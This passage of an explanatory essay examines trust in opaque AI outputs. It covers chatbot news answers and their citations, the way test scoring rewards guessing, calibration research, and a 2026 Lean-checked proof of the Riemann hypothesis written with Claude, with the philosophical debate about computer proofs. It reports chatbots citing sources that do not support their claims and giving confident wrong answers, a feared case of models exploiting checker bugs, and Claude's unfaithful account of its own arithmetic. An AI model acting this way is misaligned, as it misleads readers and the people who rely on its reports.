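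The second of these points is the weakest, because heat maps did little to help clinicians who saw a biased network's predictions. The first is stronger if developers answer only for the tests they ran, the data they used and the limits they announced. AlphaFold's developers could answer for these because experimenters had supplied structures to test it on, but they could not answer for the position of a particular atom. Koskinen could therefore say that a gap remains for individual claims, and Peters could say that the same gap exists whenever a scientist uses a method that sometimes fails.

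In news answers, the gap that matters to most users is the one for individual claims. A company that vouches only for its chatbot's average accuracy gives little reassurance to a reader who wants to know whether a particular politician has resigned.

### Links to sources

A citation can fill this gap. If a chatbot links its claim to an article, the reader can open the article, which a reporter and an editor answer for. If the article contains the claim, the chatbot's opacity no longer matters, because the reader doesn't need to trust the chatbot any more than she needs to trust a librarian who hands her a book.

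The sources that chatbots cite often don't support their answers. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the links in its part of the BBC/EBU study as "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of research. When asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the Swiss article it cited reported that the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary. Perplexity answered a question about the Gulf of Mexico with a list of nine articles, including one from 2012 about a mumps outbreak. Some links led to pages that had never existed. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes.

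How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to whether its answers are right. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of the six chatbots but ranked third for accuracy, while GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a modest connection, but readers can't treat the presence of links as a substitute for opening them.

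*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The names of the sources may still influence those who don't. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey results in which people trusted AI answers only as much as the news brands they cited. If so, citing a broadcaster for a claim it never made does damage, because it lends the broadcaster's reputation to that claim. Among answers that used a participating broadcaster as a source, 15% contained significant inaccuracies that misrepresented its reporting.

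Checking a whole answer can also take several hours, according to journalists in the BBC/EBU study. A reader who cares about one claim needs to open only one link and look for one sentence, so a citation is a good remedy for her. Even a link that fails to support the claim is useful, because she learns that she has no grounds for it yet.

### Why models guess

A chatbot could also help by indicating when it can't answer reliably. The assistants in the BBC/EBU study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test from early 2025 in which eight AI search tools had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT got 134 of 200 wrong but signalled doubt only 15 times.

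In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model trained on a single mention of a birthday can hardly tell the true date from any other. The team prove a result implying, roughly, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong when it answers. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know".

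The second stage discourages this. Developers tune and compare models with tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One guesses at the other 40 and gets 10 right, so it scores 70 but gives 30 wrong answers. The other responds "I don't know" to those 40, so it scores 60 and gives no wrong answers.

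| Points lost for each wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

The model that guesses scores higher under the usual scoring, shown in the first row. But a user would be better off with the other model, because every answer it gives is true, while three in ten of the guessing model's answers are false and nothing marks them as false.

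Kalai and colleagues propose that test-makers announce a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They want this scoring used in the main tests that companies compete on, because an extra test for honesty would have little effect while dozens of others reward guessing.

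OpenAI gave an example when it announced the paper. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer about half. Ranking the models by correct answers alone would put the older one first.

Later that year the company Artificial Analysis published *AA-Omniscience*, a test that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. Only three of the models tested scored above zero, so the rest gave more wrong answers than right on its difficult questions. The best score was 4.8 out of 100.

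Other researchers have tried to train models to state how sure they are. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues deducted from a model's score the squared gap between its stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that states 90% confidence loses 0.57 points on average, while one that states 30% loses 0.21. This training improved calibration without making the answers less accurate, whereas ordinary training on right and wrong answers made calibration worse.

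Calibration makes an admission of doubt useful. A chatbot that attached "this may be wrong" to every answer would help no more than the notice OpenAI already displays.

Being more willing to admit ignorance would help chatbots avoid some errors about the news, but probably not the error about the Pope. Nothing in the older training text would have made a model doubt that Francis was Pope, and its confidence would have been justified on any test written before April 2025. To be calibrated about the news, a chatbot also has to estimate how likely a fact is to have changed since its information was last updated. Full Fact found that this was still a weakness in 2026. Until chatbots do this well, a user who asks who holds an office can guard against an outdated answer by checking the date on the source.

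## A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A reader needs a source outside the chatbot to check its claim about who holds an office. A complete mathematical proof contains its own evidence, and a computer can check it. In November 2026, computer checking let mathematicians accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject, within a day, although an AI model had found much of the proof and nobody had read all of it.

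The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so we can picture it as a point on a plane. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that all these other points lie on the line where the real part is ½. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this, if true, would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

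Nobody can settle the question by checking the points one at a time. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, describes a project that checked the hypothesis by computer for imaginary parts up to 100 million. The check took 240 million lines of code, and an exception could still have existed beyond that range.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, about a family of functions similar to zeta. There was no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000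 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### How a program checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. For example, a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 uses the definitions 2 = 1 + 1, 3 = 2 + 1 and 4 = 3 + 1, and the rule that *a* + (*b* + *c*) = (*a* + *b*) + *c*.

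1. 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1), by the definition of 2.
2. 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1, by the rule, with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1.
3. (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4, by the definitions of 3 and 4.

To check line 2, a program puts the three numbers into the rule and compares the result with the line, symbol by symbol. If the line ended in "+ 2", the symbols wouldn't match and the program would reject the proof. It would also reject Gottfried Leibniz's own version, which skipped the line. Gottlob Frege pointed out the gap in 1884.

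Lean works on the same principle but with more powerful rules. Its proofs can also cite Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has already checked. People used to translate proofs into such languages by hand. Hales reports that translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 an Anthropic model wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

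The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof. A model may have reached a line by a guess that nobody can explain, but the line still has to follow from earlier ones by the rules.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

The day after the release, members of the communities that work on Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed earlier that month in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

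| Question | How a proof could fail | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It leaves out a condition | It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it all? | Lean reports an error | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It proves something that only looks similar | Two programs matched its theorem to Mathlib's statement |
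| Is the proof valid? | It exploits a bug in the checker | Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted it |

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ if *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. He gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because it allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

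A valid proof can also establish less than people think. Buzzard looked at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October. In about 38 of them, the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

### What a person still has to trust

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate doesn't guarantee that a statement means what its reader thinks it means. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. For the Riemann hypothesis this is manageable. Sutherland (2026) reproduces the one-line statement in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The statement is that if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½.

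Other theorems are much harder to state. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture, which needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. A recent computer-checked proof that classifies the "finite simple groups", the building blocks of finite symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

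People also have to trust the checkers. Lean sends every proof through a small program called the kernel, so a bug elsewhere in Lean can't make a false proof pass. But in *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some feared that a model might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, but Breitner had not seen one do this without being told to.

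Independent checkers reduce this risk, since different programs are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. That proof assumes standard set theory, as most of mathematics does. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes on a powerful computer. Sutherland confirmed that the Riemann proof uses no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

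Computers can fail too, but random faults would have to hide the same error on many different machines. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and so did Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The checkers decided whether the proof passed, so Claude was not marking its own work. Anyone who has a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the proof and run the checkers again.

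### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that it passed all the checks the next day. A person reading one line a minute for eight hours a day would need 97 years for the original and about five months for the shorter proof.

More than 99.5% of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, and the proof had been impossible to survey largely because of how Claude had written it. The checkers confirmed that the short proof establishes everything the long one did. As far as anyone knows, a neural network's parameters can't be condensed in this way. A short description of a large network usually leaves out part of what the network does.

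A short proof isn't necessarily easy to read, though. The version that Sernau's team released for readers has 300,000 lines, about four times as many as the compact one. The argument behind a long formal proof can also be well understood. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows a published 1995 account of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's argument. Number theorists already understood that argument before a machine wrote it out in full.

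The Riemann proof also differs from a network in that each of its lines is an inference, and so a ground for the theorem that a person can read and check. A single weight in Claude expresses no claim about prime numbers. All the grounds for the theorem are written down, although nobody has read all of them.

### The four colour theorem

Philosophers began to argue about computer proofs long before neural networks could write them. According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring countries the same colour. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the proof to 1,834 cases, which a computer took more than a month to check. Duede and Davey (2024) note in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the theorem still has no proof that people can check without a computer.

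In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that such a proof changes what kind of knowledge mathematicians have. Mathematical knowledge had seemed to be *a priori*, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on observation or experiment. But Tymoczko said that anyone who believes the four colour theorem relies on the premise that carefully written programs usually give true results. That is a claim about equipment, and nobody can establish it by pure reasoning. If Tymoczko is right, people know the theorem the way they know the temperature from a thermometer, because they have reason to trust the source.

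Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998, using an argument about memory. A mathematician on page 40 of a proof relies on her memory of having proved something on page 3, but she doesn't add "my memory is usually reliable" to her premises. If she had to add it, almost all mathematics would be empirical. Burge held that she may believe what she seems to remember unless she has a reason to doubt it, and that her justification for the theorem is the reasoning she remembers.

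Burge thought that Appel and Haken's computer was more like memory than like a thermometer. It went through the cases as they would have done, only faster, and at any moment they could in principle have said which case it was checking and how. Because the computer was carrying out their reasoning, their justification was a priori, although they would have lost it if they had learned that the computer was faulty.

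An obvious objection is that people had to test the computer and the program before relying on them. Duede and Davey reply that the reasoning supports the theorem, and that the tests only showed that the machine could carry it out. Someone who needs glasses to read a proof may have had an eye test, but the result isn't a premise of the proof.

This defence works best when the user has no particular reason for doubt. If she learns that the program has a bug, she can't simply rely on the reasoning it was supposed to carry out. She needs evidence that the bug didn't affect the result, and that evidence may well be empirical.

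### Why a checker can make up for an opaque network

Burge also considered a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right before, people have a good inductive reason to believe the next theorem, but they don't share the reasoning behind it. Duede and Davey say that a neural network puts us in the same position. Their argument has two parts, which run as follows:

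1. A computer's output can directly give us a priori mathematical knowledge only if the computer is doing our reasoning for us.
2. We can regard it as doing so only if we know what procedure it follows.
3. Nobody knows this about a typical neural network, so its bare verdict gives at most inductive support.
4. A proof checker can follow a procedure that we do know.
5. If such a checker accepts a proof that the network has written, we know a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true.

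They illustrate step 3 with an imaginary network that judges whether the cases in a problem like Appel and Haken's can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake in tests, and it approves all 1,834 cases. This is strong evidence, but we would know only that the network was usually right, not that anything had carried out the colouring argument. Step 3 applies only to typical networks, and the small network that adds on a clock face might be an exception because researchers recovered most of its procedure.

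A person can sometimes do the checking herself. In a real case that Duede and Davey describe, a language model wrote programs that searched for large "cap sets", which are collections of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, one program found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Mathematicians confirmed that it was a cap set, so it didn't matter that they couldn't follow how the model came up with the program. The mathematicians who used a network to find a theorem about knots also benefited from separating discovery from justification.

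Step 5 deals with proofs too long for anyone to check. Duede and Davey imagine a checker that goes through a stored proof as a person would. At any time we could say what it is doing, such as checking whether inference 15,435 follows by a standard rule. We would then know the theorem because of the checker, whose workings we understand, rather than because of the network. If the network only announced that it had a proof but couldn't write it down, its track record would again be our only evidence.

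### Does the Riemann proof fit the argument?

Alpöge's release comes very close to the case that Duede and Davey imagined two years earlier. An opaque model helped write a formal proof far too long to read, and programs with known rules accepted it. The Lean proof establishes the theorem itself, no matter how unreliable Claude may be, whereas the proofs researchers have written about the accuracy of small transformers show only how often the network is right.

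Step 5 still omits that someone has to read the statement. A checker can verify that a string of symbols follows from the axioms, but a person has to recognise that string as the Riemann hypothesis. Here the statement was short and experts had already examined it. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is longer, so someone could have a correct formal proof and still be unsure what it had proved.

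The argument also depends on people knowing how the checker works, and a checker can be opaque to some people but not to others. Breitner knows how con-leche works. Most number theorists have never looked inside a proof checker, so they depend on Breitner and others who have. But mathematicians already depended on one another in this way, since very few of those who believe Fermat's Last Theorem have worked through Wiles's proof.

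The bugs found in 2026 are a more serious difficulty. Burge holds that we may rely on a resource for reasoning as long as we have no reason to doubt it, but the bugs were a reason to doubt any single checker. The Lean community removed that doubt by running several checkers on different machines and comparing the results. Tymoczko could say that scientists check their instruments in the same way, and that belief in the theorem therefore rests partly on an experiment.

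A defender of Burge could answer that a mathematician who rechecks her proof after a sleepless night is also removing a doubt, yet nobody would call her theorem empirical. Con-leche strengthens this answer because the reason to trust its rules is a mathematical proof rather than a record of success. But a physical computer still has to run it, and people trust computers because of experience.

The two sides agree on how strong the evidence is, so I don't expect their disagreement about how to classify it to change anyone's confidence in the theorem.

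Either way, a mathematician who doubts a step of the Riemann proof can look it up, whereas a doctor who knows that the retina network is usually right can't use that record to explain the conclusion that a particular patient is a woman.

### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Suppose someone adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 on a calculator and gets 5,050. She now knows the sum. If she pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, she gets 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and she can see why the sum is 5,050. She can also use the same method to add the numbers up to 1,000.

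Mathematicians are in the same position with the Riemann hypothesis as the person with the calculator. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The checkers confirmed that every step follows, but they don't show which steps contain the important ideas.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that such a proof fails to do what proofs are for. They think a proof should be something mathematicians can share, understand and gain insight from. It should also free them from taking anyone's word for the theorem, because each of them can in principle go through the proof alone. Duede also co-wrote the 2024 paper, but the two positions are compatible, because a checker can let people know that a theorem is true without giving them the understanding they expect from a proof.

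De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that proofs people can read often contain gaps and small mistakes. For example, Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. That day, Masullo's readable draft gave people less reason to believe the hypothesis than Alpöge's proof did, even though they couldn't read Alpöge's.

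"Empty" is also too strong, because a theorem can be useful to people who don't know why it is true. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds. The Lean proof removes that condition, so people can rely on the test without understanding the proof.

But De Toffoli and Duede are right that something important is missing. Someone who understands a proof can often adapt it to a new problem, as the pairing trick works for other sums, while someone who knows only the result has to start again. For a similar reason, in a 2026 lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao urged his fellow mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs. He wanted each result to end up with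 "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied this idea to three AI-assisted results released on the same day. A proof about the equations of an ideal fluid had a readable paper. The paper for a proof about a more realistic fluid had a clear general strategy but needed more work. The Riemann proof ranked last because it existed only in Lean, and Tao expected it to take some time to digest.

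That work began almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three stages:

1. Deep results from number theory put an upper limit on certain sums over the prime numbers.
2. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the line would leave a trace in those sums that the limit rules out.
3. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left of the line as well, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on.

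This tells a mathematician who accepts the upper limit roughly why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most of the difficulty lies in proving that limit. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the limit from thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Someone who read the whole guide would understand the argument much better but would still depend on the Lean proof to know that the theorem is true.

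Explanations like these also need checking against the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue, in a paper Torres describes, that a successful Lean check may be no evidence for the written argument that accompanies it. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof of an earlier result about fluids doesn't correspond to its written proof. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 had the same fault. The Riemann proof at first had no written version, so this problem couldn't arise, but every guide that people now write could introduce it. A reader needs a faithful guide to learn why *this* proof works, but could learn why the hypothesis is true equally well from a different correct proof.

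### Where there are checkers and where there are none

Proof checkers are becoming ordinary tools in mathematics. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that AI has made it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers, and provides instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Some answers can be checked without a formal proof. If a network outputs 89 and 97 as factors of 8,633, a reader can check the answer by multiplying them.

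Programmers can also use proof checkers when they can state exactly what a program should do. Con-leche is an example, because "never accept a false theorem" is precise enough to prove. "Detect pneumonia" is too vague to prove, since no formula defines what pneumonia looks like in an X-ray. A checker could confirm that slightly brightening an X-ray never changes a pneumonia network's answer, but that answer might still be wrong.

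Duede and Davey leave open how far scientists could use similar checkers with opaque systems outside mathematics. Biologists can compare predicted protein structures with X-ray maps, and readers can compare chatbot answers with news reports. But these checks depend on observation, so they can't give the kind of support that Lean gives a theorem.

A program could still check the reasoning in such cases. If a chatbot wrote out a diagnosis in a formal language, the program could confirm that white spots inside a child's cheeks, together with the rule about Koplik's spots, make measles likely. Someone would still have to look in the child's mouth to confirm that the spots are there.
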